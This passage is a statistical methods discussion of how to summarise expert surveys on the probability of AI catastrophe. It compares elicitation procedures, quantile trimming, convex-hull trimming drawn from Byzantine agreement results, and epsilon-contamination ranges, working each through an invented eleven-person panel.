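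Before anyone gives a number, the panel meets to agree on what each question means. Earlier European risk assessment exercises showed that much of the apparent disagreement came from misreading the problem. The experts then go through each other's models and data, and the facilitator checks that each listener can explain a colleague's reasoning back, whether or not they accept it. After one of the committee's trial workshops, a participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees."

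Each expert first gives their own estimate, then estimates what the whole informed community would conclude after the same discussions. An expert can consistently believe that 99% is right and that most colleagues would say 5%. In the committee's ground-motion workshops, experts who disagreed about the best single model gave very similar weights when asked to distribute them across the whole range of models.

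Budnitz and colleagues liked equal weights because the facilitator then doesn't have to say who the best expert is. But they required that the experts be equally credible, depend on each other's data and models to the same degree, and together be a fair sample of the wider community. The last condition often fails when one panellist holds a rare view. Suppose a panel of n people has one such member, and n − 1 people join, each sharing the view of a different one of the other members. The rare view should then get a weight of 1/(2n − 1), and each of the other views 2/(2n − 1).

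The committee treats an interpretation as an outlier only if it is far from everyone else's and the facilitator and other panel members judge that the expert cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. Its example is an expert who gave a probability of 1 to earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Mercalli scale of damage, throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a fifth of the total weight. If the expert agrees that perhaps one specialist in a hundred would share the view, the facilitator can give it a weight of 1/100 without deciding whether it is correct.

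The formula gives the invented panel's 99% answer a weight of 1/21, which lowers the mean from 16% to 12%. A weight of 1/100 lowers the mean to about 8.6%. The raw range is 0.0001% to 99% in every case, because it ignores weights. The committee's remedy is for averages, so an analyst who wants to report a range needs a different method.

One of their shortcuts also doesn't work for a range. They advised against arguing over an outlier whose weight hardly affects the result, as is often the case with unusually low estimates. Leaving out the invented panel's 0.0001% answer raises the mean only from 16% to 17.6%, but it raises the bottom of the range a thousandfold.

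Budnitz and colleagues wanted formal criteria for removing people from a panel, discussed with the panel in advance. They quoted a study of the planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, whose rules allowed removing someone for failing to do the work, for hostility, or for promoting one theory to the exclusion of all others. The last rule comes close to removing people for their opinions. On an AI panel, it could exclude a respondent at 99% who finds one argument for catastrophe decisive, or one near zero who finds the whole idea confused. An analyst would do better to ask whether respondents have considered the opposing arguments than whether they give them any weight.

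### Objections to the procedure

The National Research Council panel was impressed by the facilitated workshops but had reservations about much else. It doubted that experts can truly assess a whole community's views on every relevant issue, as the second round of answers requires. It found the committee's appendix on combining opinions hard to follow, recommended treating the formulas there as examples, and suggested that a facilitator's judgement might be at least as valid. It thought some of the statistics were more elaborate than the data justified. The panel had asked the committee to document how it drew its lessons from earlier studies, but the final report did not supply the details. The full procedure is expensive, so the panel expected it to be used only for major critical facilities.

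Surveys make the first of these doubts less serious for AI catastrophe, since an analyst can look up how common a view is instead of asking panellists to guess. But the result depends on which community the analyst compares the answer with. High answers were more common among the 2026 summit attendees than among the AI authors surveyed in 2023, so a respondent at 99% would look less isolated among the attendees, although the two surveys asked different questions. An isolated answer can also be right, and how often that happens is a separate question.

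Discussion among experts can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also let strong personalities dominate, a risk that Budnitz and colleagues acknowledged. In *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) noted that conventional elicitation emphasizes the experts' independence, while the SSHAC procedure relies on their interaction. They added that the guidelines contain no measure of whether a panel has represented the wider community. Few XPT participants changed their minds, so much of their disagreement probably went beyond confusion over terms.

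A careful procedure does not always make experts look more certain. The SSHAC process is still used for critical facilities, and *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2* (Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the effect of local soil and rock on shaking, which analysts had often handled separately. At the report's two test sites, the uncertainty in parts of that step was at least as large as the uncertainty about earthquake sources and ground motion. An analyst who checks an AI panel's answers properly may likewise find that a respondent who answered 99% meant it.

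## Trimming the range by quantiles

Checking can't catch every unsound answer, since a respondent who misread the question may misread the follow-up too. Trimming protects the range against unsound answers without identifying them. The analyst removes the k lowest and the k highest answers and reports the interval that remains. If x₍₁₎ is the lowest answer and x₍ₙ₎ the highest, the k-trimmed range is

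$$R_k = [\,x_{(k+1)},\; x_{(n-k)}\,], \qquad k < n/2.$$

For the invented panel of eleven, this gives:

| k | k-trimmed range | Answers left | Odds at the top ÷ odds at the bottom | Breakdown point of each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% to 99% | 11 | 99 million | 1/11 (9%) |
| 1 | 0.1% to 30% | 9 | 428 | 2/11 (18%) |
| 2 | 0.5% to 20% | 7 | 50 | 3/11 (27%) |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | 5 | 11 | 4/11 (36%) |
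| 4 | 2% to 8% | 3 | 4.3 | 5/11 (45%) |

At k = 5 only the median, 5%, remains. The trimmed mean removes the same answers and averages the rest. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, credit the statistician John Tukey with proposing it in 1962 for data with outliers. As k increases from 0 to its largest possible value, the trimmed mean moves from the ordinary mean to the median, and the trimmed range narrows from the raw range to the median.

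Analysts of large surveys usually cut a fixed share α of the answers from each end instead of a fixed number, and set k to αn rounded down. The "middle 90%" of a survey is what remains after cutting 5% from each end, and the "middle half" is what remains after cutting 25%. With eleven respondents, a 10% cut removes one answer from each end, but a 5% cut removes none, so the middle 90% of the invented panel is the same as its raw range.

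Many spreadsheet programs would give a different result because they interpolate between neighbouring answers. A common formula puts the middle 90% of the invented panel at 0.05% to 64.5%. The upper end is the midpoint between the answers of 30% and 99%, so the extreme answer still raises it. Cutting whole answers avoids this, and the guarantee below depends on doing so.

### What the trimmed range guarantees

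If at most k answers are unsound, the k-trimmed range lies within the range of the sound answers. At least one of the k + 1 lowest answers must be sound, because at most k are unsound. The lower end of the trimmed range is the highest of these k + 1 answers, so it can't be lower than that sound answer. The same argument applies to the upper end.

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved this for networks of computers that must settle on nearly the same number, for example to synchronise their clocks, while some may send false values. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) gives the reason. Trimming removes every false value except those between two correct ones, and these can't widen the range.

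The k-trimmed range is the widest interval guaranteed to lie within the range of the sound answers, whichever k answers are unsound. If the k lowest answers are the unsound ones, any number below the trimmed range is also below every sound answer. The same argument applies to numbers above the trimmed range if the k highest answers are unsound.

If the respondents at 30% and 99% both misread the question, the sound answers run from 0.0001% to 20%. The 2-trimmed range, 0.5% to 20%, lies inside that interval, but the 1-trimmed range extends to 30% because it allows for only one unsound answer.

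Unsound answers can remain after trimming even when the guarantee holds. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, give an example in which a dishonest report lies between two honest ones, so trimming one report from each end leaves only the dishonest one. Likewise, if two experts soundly answer 1% and 20% and a third answers 8% by mistake, the 1-trimmed range consists of the mistaken 8%, which lies between the sound answers as guaranteed.

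Wu and Shi also prove that no method can recover the average of the honest reports when nobody knows which ones are honest. Suppose three experts answer 2%, 5% and 8%, and one of them is unsound. The sound average is 3.5% if the unsound expert is the one at 8%, and 6.5% if it is the one at 2%. The data are identical in both cases. The 1-trimmed range is 5%, which is within the range of the sound answers either way. Trimming can guarantee this because staying within that range is a weaker requirement than recovering the average.

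The guarantee also does not cover the true probability of catastrophe, so if every sound respondent is wrong in the same direction, the trimmed range will be wrong too.

### The cost in sound answers

Trimming removes 2k answers, so if at most k of all the answers are unsound, at least half of those removed are sound. If everyone on the invented panel answered carefully, trimming with k = 1 discards two considered opinions. The trimmed range then no longer describes the spread of opinion on the panel, and a reader who thinks it does will wrongly conclude that nobody answered 99%.

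Trimming by quantiles means the analyst doesn't have to decide whose view is indefensible. It removes extreme answers whether they come from a typing error or a careful dissenter, and it removes the same share from the high and low ends. Some analysts will see this as fair, others as a refusal to look at the reasons behind the answers.

Trimming does more harm if the analyst has already checked the answers. If the respondent at 99% turns out to have meant 1%, a further cut of k = 1 narrows the corrected range from 0.0001%–30% to 0.1%–20%, although the only known error is already gone. The number k should cover only the unsound answers that may remain after checking.

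### How much a few answers can still move the ends

The breakdown point of each end of the k-trimmed range is (k + 1)/n. If k respondents switch to 100%, trimming removes their answers and the upper end stays below 100%, provided that nobody else answered 100%. If k + 1 switch, one answer of 100% remains and becomes the upper end. Trimming one answer from each end (k = 1) therefore doubles the breakdown point of the raw range, from 1/11 to 2/11. To stretch the range to 0–100%, k + 1 people must switch to each extreme, or four of the eleven when k = 1.

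Even below the breakdown point, bad answers can move the ends a long way. Suppose the invented panel's median respondent types 100% instead of 5% by mistake. The two highest answers are now 99% and 100%, so a cut of k = 1 removes only the 100%, and the upper end rises from 30% to 99%. The guarantee still holds, because the 99% was a sound answer.

The damage depends on the gap between the last answer removed and the first one kept. With k = 3, the same slip moves the upper end only from 10% to 20%. An analyst can check this gap at each cut. If it is large, one more error could shift the reported range a great deal.

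### What happens as the panel grows

Like the raw range, a trimmed range with a fixed k can widen but never narrow as more people answer. A new low answer moves every answer above it up one rank, so the answer at rank k + 1 either stays the same or falls. If 2% of a population holds an extreme view, the 1-trimmed range of a random panel of 100 still has a 60% chance of including it, compared with 87% for the raw range.

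Cutting a fixed share of answers from each end solves this problem. With a 10% cut, the upper end of the range reaches a given high answer only if more than a tenth of the panel gives that answer or a higher one. In a large random panel, that share will be close to the share in the population. The table gives the chance that the upper end reaches the highest answer in the population when a given share of people hold it.

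| | Panel of 10 | Panel of 100 | Panel of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw range, view held by 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% cut from each end, view held by 5% | 9% | 1% | under 0.001% |
| 10% cut from each end, view held by 15% | 46% | 90% | over 99.9% |

As the panel grows, the range more reliably excludes extreme views held by less than a tenth of the population and includes those held by more than a tenth. Its ends converge on the population's 10% and 90% quantiles, with a tenth of all opinions below the first and a tenth above the second. The exception is a population with a gap in opinion exactly at the cut, where the end can keep jumping from one side of the gap to the other. *Strong limit theorems for empirical halfspace depth trimmed regions* (2023) extends the study of such limits to data with several numbers per respondent.

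Quantile ranges, unlike raw ranges, can be compared between surveys of different sizes. But as a survey grows, its quantiles converge to the quantiles of opinion among the people who were likely to answer, so a bigger survey of the same self-selected group gives a more exact picture of that group.

In a small panel, one more respondent can abruptly narrow the range because the number of answers removed is rounded down. A 5% cut at each end removes nobody from a panel of 19 but one person from each end of a panel of 20. It is clearer to remove a fixed number of answers from small panels and a percentage from large ones.

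### Choosing how much to trim

The guarantee requires an upper bound on the number of unsound answers, and that bound must be based on something other than how the answers look. Follow-up interviews from a similar survey are a good source. Suppose they suggest that each answer independently has a 5% chance of being unsound. A panel of eleven then has about a 10% chance of containing more than one unsound answer and about a 1.5% chance of containing more than two, so k = 2 is a reasonable choice. If each answer has a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance of more than two is 9% and the chance of more than three is about 2%, which favours k = 3.

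The assumption of independence matters because a badly worded question misleads many respondents at once, as the Livermore questionnaires did. A small k does not protect the range when half of the panel has misunderstood the question.

For a large survey, the cut should be somewhat larger than the expected share of unsound answers. Suppose an analyst expects 5% of 1,321 answers to be unsound and trims exactly 5%. If all the unsound answers fall at one end, they will outnumber the trimmed answers about half the time. In their simulations, Wu and Shi trimmed five percentage points more than their assumed bound, up to a limit of 40% from each end.

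The bound need not be exact. *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows that any upper bound on the share of corrupted data is enough for a version of the trimmed mean, though the error its theorem allows grows with the bound. For ranges, too, a larger k than necessary keeps the guarantee but makes the reported range narrower. If the invented panel has one unsound answer and the analyst allows for four, the reported range of 2% to 8% lies within the sound range but leaves out most of it.

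The analyst should fix k or α before seeing the answers. Otherwise the analyst can choose 99%, 30%, 20%, 10% or 8% as the upper end of the invented panel's range. A company that wants to report that experts put the risk at no more than 10% can pick k = 3 and describe it as a standard robust method. Even an honest analyst may be tempted to raise k until an absurd-looking answer drops out. That treats the answer as unsound because it is extreme, and avoiding that inference was a good reason for trimming.

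Some methods choose k from the data. Oliveira and colleagues leave these aside, noting that the theory behind them needs much stronger assumptions, including that the distribution is symmetric around its median. Answers on AI catastrophe are far from symmetric. The mean is three times the median in both the invented panel and the 2023 survey of AI authors.

Lugosi and Mendelson use half of the data to set the cut-off values and the other half to compute the average. A survey with a thousand respondents could split its answers this way to test where a cut should fall, but eleven respondents are too few to split.

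### When many people answer zero

Trimming 5% from each end of the 2023 survey of AI authors removes the lowest 66 and highest 66 of its 1,321 answers, but Kauk's middle 90% still starts at 0.

If no more than 66 answers in the survey are unsound, at least one of the zeros must be a considered answer, and the range should include it. But trimming protects against scattered errors, and many of the zeros may have the same cause, such as respondents rounding small probabilities down to a whole percentage. In that case more than 66 answers are unsound, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

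Raising the cut until the zeros disappear would be the kind of after-the-fact choice described above. If it is too late to ask again in finer units, the analyst can report the lower end as "under 0.5%", provided the form or the respondents' habits support that reading.

With fewer zeros, the result can depend on a small change in the cut. The XPT had seven zeros among its 163 answers. A 4% cut removes six answers from each end and leaves a lower end of 0. A 5% cut removes eight, and the lower end becomes the second-lowest non-zero answer. The two lower ends look the same on a percentage scale, but Bayesian updating can change only the non-zero one.

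The 5% cut lowers the upper end of the AI authors' range from 100% to 70%. Evidence ten times as probable in a safe world as in one headed for catastrophe would leave a probability of 100% unchanged but lower one of 70% to about 19%.

### Trimming by rank or by distance

The k-trimmed range removes answers by rank. An analyst could instead remove the answers furthest from some centre, which seems closer to the ordinary idea of an outlier, but distance depends on the scale.

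In percentage points, the invented panel's 99% answer is 83 points from the mean and its 0.0001% answer is 16, so the 99% is trimmed first. The order reverses in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which equal steps multiply the odds by equal factors). The odds of the 99% answer are about 1,900 times the median's, while the odds of the 0.0001% answer are about 53,000 times lower than the median's, so the 0.0001% is trimmed first. An answer of exactly 0 is infinitely far away in log-odds and would always be among the first trimmed.

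The choice between percentage points and odds depends on what the reader wants to know. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many deaths to expect, and odds for estimating how much evidence would change someone's mind.

Rank trimming avoids the choice of scale. Converting percentages to odds or log-odds doesn't change the order of the answers, so the same people drop out. New evidence doesn't change the order either if the whole panel interprets it in the same way, so the analyst can trim before or after it arrives. If a discovery is ten times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the 1-trimmed range moves from 0.1%–30% to about 1%–81% either way.

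Unlike quantile trimming, trimming by distance from the mean in percentage points can remove different respondents before and after the panel updates on the same evidence. If the evidence is a hundred times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the invented panel's mean rises to 65%. The answer that was 99% is now 35 points above the mean, and the answer that was 0.0001% is 65 points below it. The analyst would remove the 99% respondent before the evidence and the 0.0001% respondent after it.

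Distance from the mean is also a weak test because extreme answers shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation. A common rule removes any answer more than three standard deviations from the mean. It keeps the invented panel's 99% answer, which lies 2.85 standard deviations away. If the mean and standard deviation were calculated from the other ten answers alone, the 99% answer would lie about nine standard deviations away. In a panel of ten or fewer, the rule can never remove an answer, because the largest possible distance in a panel of n people is (n − 1)/√n standard deviations, which is 2.85 for ten people.

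An analyst might remove the answer furthest from the mean, recalculate the mean and repeat. In the invented panel, this removes 99%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 8%, in that order. After four removals, the range is 0.0001% to 8%, whereas removing four answers by rank trimming leaves a range of 0.5% to 20%.

Trimming by distance also loses the guarantee that the range stays within the sound answers. Suppose three experts answer 0%, 1% and 10%, and the 0% is a slip. Removing the answer furthest from the median discards the 10% and leaves a range of 0 to 1%, which extends below both sound answers. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes a similar defect in minimum diameter averaging, which averages the group of reports lying closest together. The result may fall outside the convex hull of the honest reports.

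Trimming by distance has the advantage of adapting to how the answers are spread. If eleven experts all answer between 4% and 6%, a distance rule can keep every answer, while rank trimming still removes at least two. A distance rule can also remove three answers from one end and none from the other, which makes sense if the errors all go one way. But the analyst has to fix its scale, centre and threshold in advance, whereas rank trimming needs only k.

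### Trimming over several outcomes

Catastrophe by 2100 includes catastrophe by 2050, so a respondent should give it at least as high a probability. If every respondent does, trimming the answers for each date separately causes no contradiction. The j respondents with the lowest answers for 2100 all gave answers for 2050 that are no higher than the j-th lowest answer for 2100, so the j-th lowest answer for 2050 is no higher either. This holds for every j, so each end of the trimmed range for 2050 is no higher than the same end for 2100, even if trimming removes different people at each date. The same reasoning applies whenever one event includes another.

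Trimming can produce inconsistent ranges when outcomes are mutually exclusive. Suppose a survey distinguishes extinction, disempowerment without extinction, and neither, and each of three experts is certain of a different one. Each outcome then receives answers of 0%, 0% and 100%. Trimming one answer from each end (k = 1) removes one 0% and the 100%, so the range for every outcome is 0% to 0%. But one of the three must happen, so their probabilities can't all be zero.

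Less extreme opinions cause the same problem. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with four computers, one of them faulty. Each of the three honest computers gives a probability of two thirds to a different outcome and one sixth to each of the other two. If the computers settle each probability separately, they may agree on one sixth for every outcome, and the probabilities then add up to only one half.

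Even when trimming each outcome separately leaves some distributions, it can admit ones that no weighted average of the sound experts' views would give. If one sound expert gives 10% to extinction and 10% to disempowerment, and another gives 30% to each, every weighted average gives the two outcomes equal probability. Separate ranges of 10–30% would also allow 10% for extinction with 30% for disempowerment. Melnyk (2026), in *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls*, points out that treating each coordinate separately guarantees only that the result lies in a box around the sound inputs, which can be larger than their convex hull, the set of their weighted averages.

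#### Trimming the outcomes together

Vaidya and Garg's repair works with convex hulls. For every possible group S of n − k experts, take the hull of that group's distributions, and keep only the distributions that belong to all of these hulls:

$$T_k = \bigcap_{|S| = n-k} \text{hull}(S).$$

If at most k experts are unsound, at least one group contains only sound experts. Every point in T_k lies in that group's hull, so it is a weighted average of sound opinions. For a yes-or-no event, T_k is the k-trimmed range, because the groups' highest minimum is x₍ₖ₊₁₎ and their lowest maximum is x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎.

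With d + 1 exclusive outcomes, a distribution has d free numbers, since the last follows from the others. Vaidya and Garg prove that T_k always contains at least one distribution if

$$n \ge (d+1)k + 1.$$

A short proof uses Helly's theorem from geometry. It states that if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then some point is common to all the sets. Each group leaves out k experts, so any d + 1 groups together leave out at most (d + 1)k. If the panel has more than (d + 1)k members, some expert belongs to all d + 1 groups, and that expert's distribution lies in all their hulls. By Helly's theorem, all the hulls share a distribution. Vaidya and Garg instead use Helge Tverberg's theorem on splitting points into groups whose hulls overlap.

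The same argument explains why separate trimming seems to need fewer experts. Dufay, Ghinea and Paramonov (2026), in *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication*, record that boxes in any number of dimensions all share a point if every two of them overlap. Any two groups share an expert when n is at least 2k + 1, so the separately trimmed ranges always form a nonempty box. In the example of the three certain experts, the box contains only the point that gives zero to every outcome, which isn't a probability distribution.

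Joint trimming therefore allows fewer unsound answers as the number of outcomes grows. For a panel of eleven:

| Exclusive outcomes | Largest k that always leaves a distribution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 |

The formula requires at least four experts for three outcomes and k = 1, so the three certain experts are too few. Drawn as points, they are the corners of a triangle. The hull of each pair is one side, and the three sides have no point in common. If a fourth expert joins them, T_1 contains only the fourth expert's answer. One person then determines the entire result, which trimming was supposed to prevent, so a panel should be well above the minimum size.

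#### Depth, and how to compute the set

Statisticians describe the same construction using Tukey depth, which measures how far inside a cloud of data a point lies. The depth of a distribution is the smallest number of experts whose removal would leave it outside the hull of the remaining answers. *Private Center Points and Learning of Halfspaces* (Beimel, Moran and colleagues, 2019) states this definition in geometric terms. T_k consists of the distributions with a depth of at least k + 1. In the invented panel, 20% has depth 3, because removing the three respondents at 20%, 30% and 99% would leave it above every remaining answer, so it belongs to the 2-trimmed range but not the 3-trimmed range.

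An equivalent description of T_k is easier to explain to an audience. *How to Find a Point in the Convex Hull Privately* (2020) describes the region of a given depth as an intersection of half-spaces. Here, a half-space is a linear condition on the probabilities, such as "extinction is at most half as likely as disempowerment". T_k contains exactly the distributions that meet every linear condition met by at least n − k of the experts' answers. If ten of eleven experts' answers satisfy the condition about extinction and disempowerment, so does everything in T_1. Trimming each probability's range separately doesn't preserve such relationships.

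Vaidya and Garg show how to find a member of the set by linear programming. The program needs one block of constraints for every group of n − k experts. Eleven experts, three outcomes and k = 3 give 165 groups and 1,322 variables, a problem an ordinary computer can solve easily. The number of groups grows very quickly when k increases with the size of the panel, so a survey of a thousand people needs methods that work with the half-spaces directly.

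*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* describes the method as only of theoretical interest in machine learning, because it requires more participants than dimensions and each report may contain millions of numbers. This requirement is not a problem for expert surveys with three or four outcomes.

Work on computer networks often requires n to be more than three times k even for a single number, because a faulty computer can send different values to different recipients and the working computers must still agree. An analyst who collects all the answers in one place doesn't have that problem and needs only the condition above.

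## Building the range around a central estimate with epsilon-contamination

No matter how an analyst trims the answers to a yes-or-no question, each end of the reported range is still one person's answer. With epsilon-contamination, the analyst instead picks a central estimate, such as the panel's median, gives it most of the weight, and lets the small remaining share, ε, go to any other opinion.

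The statistician Peter Huber introduced mixtures of this kind to model outliers (Ruggeri 2018, *Bayesian Robustness*). Most observations follow the assumed distribution, and a small share can come from anywhere. In 1973 Huber applied the same mixture to a prior, the distribution that expresses someone's opinion before the evidence arrives (Sivaganesan 1993, *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*). These mixtures then became a tool of robust Bayesian analysis, the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs (Berger, *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*). *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner 1986) describes ε as the amount of error that one thinks possible in the original prior. That paper concerns a single stated prior that may be slightly wrong. A panel has no prior of its own, but an analyst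 can treat its median as one.

### The bounds for one event

Let p₀ be the central estimate of the probability of catastrophe and q any other probability for the same event. Every member of the contamination class has the form

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 + \varepsilon\, q, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

Since p rises with q, it is lowest when q is 0 and highest when q is 1. The lower and upper probabilities are therefore

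$$\underline{P} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0, \qquad \overline{P} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 + \varepsilon.$$

With the invented panel's median of 5% and an ε of 10%, the range is 4.5% to 14.5%. The same formulas give 85.5% to 95.5% for no catastrophe, so it doesn't matter whether the analyst asks about catastrophe or its absence.

The range is always ε wide, whatever the central estimate and however many people answered. New respondents can move the range only by moving the median, so a larger panel doesn't automatically produce a wider range.

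The midpoint of the range is 9.5%, almost twice the median (p₀) of 5%, because it is a weighted average of p₀ and 50%, with weight ε on the 50%. Readers who take the midpoint as the likeliest value would therefore overestimate the panel's central estimate, so the analyst should print the median next to the range.

### Why the centre should be the median

The same ε around the panel's mean of about 16% gives a range of 14.4% to 24.4%, which contains only one of the eleven answers, 20%. The 99% answer contributes more than half of the mean, so a range around the mean counts it twice, once in the centre and again in ε, the share the analyst set aside for answers like it.

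If the respondent at 99% drops out, the range around the mean falls to 6.9%–16.9% and the range around the median to 3.2%–13.2%. This lowers the upper end of the mean-based range by 7.5 points and that of the median-based range by 1.4 points. The panel's answers affect the median-based range only through the median, so both ends of that range have the median's breakdown point of 6/11.

The median is a bad centre for a panel that has split into two camps. Suppose five people answer 0.0001% and six answer 99%. The median is 99%, and an ε of 10% gives a range of 89.1% to 99.1%. If one of the six switches to 0.0001%, the median becomes 0.0001% and the range becomes practically 0 to 10%. Neither range is a useful summary of the panel, and ε would have to be about 100% to cover both camps. An analyst who finds a gap like this in the middle of the answers should report the two camps separately.

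### Extreme answers count for less, but they still count

Setting q to 99% gives 14.4%, the probability someone would reach by giving nine tenths of the weight to the median and one tenth to the respondent at 99%. Trimming one answer from each end would give that respondent's figure no influence beyond its rank. Contamination includes the figure at reduced weight, along with every other figure a single dissenter might have given.

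The range shows how far the central estimate could move if a share ε of the weight belonged elsewhere. It does not contain 99%, so it would mislead a reader who wanted to know how widely the panel's opinions vary.

Limiting q to the panel's raw range, 0.0001% to 99%, lowers the upper end only from 14.5% to 14.4%, but makes it depend on one person's answer again. If the 99% answer had been 30%, the upper end would be 7.5%. Each one-point change in the highest answer moves the upper end by ε points. Letting q run to 100% removes this dependence and raises the upper end by only a tenth of a point here. An analyst who thinks the resulting range is too wide could limit q to the 1-trimmed range instead, which gives 4.5% to 7.5% whether the top answer is 30% or 99%.

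Low answers have far less effect than high ones. Setting q to 0.0001% lowers the probability from 5% to 4.5%, and no answer could lower it further. Five of the eleven respondents gave answers of 2% or less, all below the range. The mixture can multiply a small probability many times, but it can never reduce it by more than the fraction ε. The range therefore suits a reader who worries that the median is too low, but it is nearly useless to one who suspects that the median is much too high.

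### What a value of ε means

An ε of 10% sounds like a convention, but it can have a concrete meaning. Suppose the analyst averages n answers with equal weights and decides that k of them are worthless, so that the true opinions of those k respondents could be anything. Write p̄ for the mean of the n − k answers that remain and q̄ for the unknown mean of the other k. The linear pool is then

$$\frac{(n-k)\,\bar p + k\,\bar q}{n} = \left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\bar p + \frac{k}{n}\,\bar q .$$

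Leaving k of n answers arbitrary gives a contamination class with ε = k/n, centred on the mean of the remaining answers. If the analyst leaves the invented panel's 99% answer arbitrary, the centre is 7.7% and ε is 1/11. The pooled probability then ranges from 7.0% to 16.1%. The panel's actual mean of 16.0% is near the top of that range because 99% is close to the highest possible answer. Leaving the 30% answer arbitrary as well widens the range to 4.2%–22.4%.

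The calculation assumes that the analyst knows which answers to disregard. If any k of the eleven could be the bad ones, the range is wider, and that case is part of the question of how many answers can be bad before a conclusion changes. If the analyst centres the range on the median, the exact identity no longer holds, because the result is not an average of answers, but ε can still be read as a share of the panel.

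| ε | Share of an eleven-person panel | Range around a median of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about half a respondent | 4.75% to 9.75% |
| 9.1% | one respondent | 4.5% to 13.6% |
| 18.2% | two respondents | 4.1% to 22.3% |
| 27.3% | three respondents | 3.6% to 30.9% |

The evidence that justifies a choice of k for trimming also justifies a choice of ε. The limit k = 2, which suits a 5% chance that any one answer is unsound, corresponds to ε = 2/11, or about 18%. Raising k from 2 to 3 narrows the trimmed range from 0.5%–20% to 1%–10%, but raising ε from 2/11 to 3/11 widens the contamination range from 4.1%–22.3% to 3.6%–30.9%. Widening the range makes more sense if the reader wants to know how much to trust the median, since finding more bad answers in a panel is no reason for greater confidence.

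As with k, the analyst should fix ε before seeing the answers, because each percentage point added to ε raises the upper end of the range by almost one point.

### When the event is rare

The most serious objection to the method is that it works poorly for rare events. When p₀ is much smaller than ε, the upper end of the range is approximately ε, so it reflects the analyst's choice and hardly anything about the panel. Ruggeri lists the class that allows every contamination among the "useless" ones, whose ranges are merely easy to compute.

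The table shows how serious this problem can be by applying an ε of 5% to the median expert's answers in a recent survey. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. In the survey's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

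| Scenario and date | Median expert | Contamination range, ε = 5% | Upper end ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.076% to 5.08% | 63 |
| Slow, by 2050 | 1% | 0.95% to 5.95% | 6 |
| Slow, by 2100 | 2% | 1.9% to 6.9% | 3.5 |
| Rapid, by 2030 | 1% | 0.95% to 5.95% | 6 |
| Rapid, by 2050 | 5% | 4.75% to 9.75% | 2 |
| Rapid, by 2100 | 10% | 9.5% to 14.5% | 1.5 |

For 2030, the median expert thinks catastrophe is more than twelve times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, but the upper ends of the two ranges are 5.08% and 5.95%. A minister who saw only those upper ends would wrongly conclude that the pace of progress hardly matters.

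A smaller ε doesn't fix the method. The upper end is double the central estimate when ε equals p₀/(1 − p₀), the odds of the central estimate. For a median of 5%, that ε is about 5.3%, which a careful survey might justify. For a median of 0.08%, it is 0.08%, or one bad answer in about 1,250. No follow-up to an expert survey could show that so few of its answers were unsound.

The range still has some merit, because if a minister really believes there is a 5% chance that the panel has no idea what it is talking about, 0.08% is not a safe planning figure. But the upper bound also assumes that catastrophe is certain whenever the panel is wrong, which hardly anybody believes about the years to 2030. Capping q, the probability of catastrophe if the panel is wrong, at 10% would lower the upper end to 0.58%. An analyst whose only doubt is whether progress will be slow could apply the 5% weight to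 the panel's own rapid-progress figure of 1%, which would give about 0.13%. Analysts would have to defend caps like these, but their assumptions about the world would then be stated, as they are not when only ε is given.

### Neighbourhoods that scale with the probability

Contamination is one of several ways to describe a neighbourhood of a central estimate, and others handle small probabilities differently.

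The total-variation class contains every distribution that differs from the central one by at most ε on any event. For one event, the range is p₀ − ε to p₀ + ε, cut off at 0 and 100%. Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, notes that the contamination class lies inside the total-variation class and is generally smaller. A contaminated distribution keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the central distribution's weight on any outcome, but a distribution in the total-variation class can remove that weight altogether. For rare events, total variation therefore has the same problem as contamination at the upper end, and its lower bound also reaches zero, where no evidence can raise it.

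Ruggeri also describes a class in which the permitted error is ε times the event's probability or the probability of its complement, whichever is smaller. This makes the range too narrow instead. With a central estimate of 5% and an ε of 10%, the range is 4.5% to 5.5%, and even an ε of 100% would only raise the upper end to 10%, double the central estimate. Experts on AI catastrophe disagree by much more than a factor of two.

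An odds-ratio class sets the limits as multiples of the odds. It contains every probability whose odds lie within a factor c of the central odds:

$$\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \;\le\; c\cdot\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

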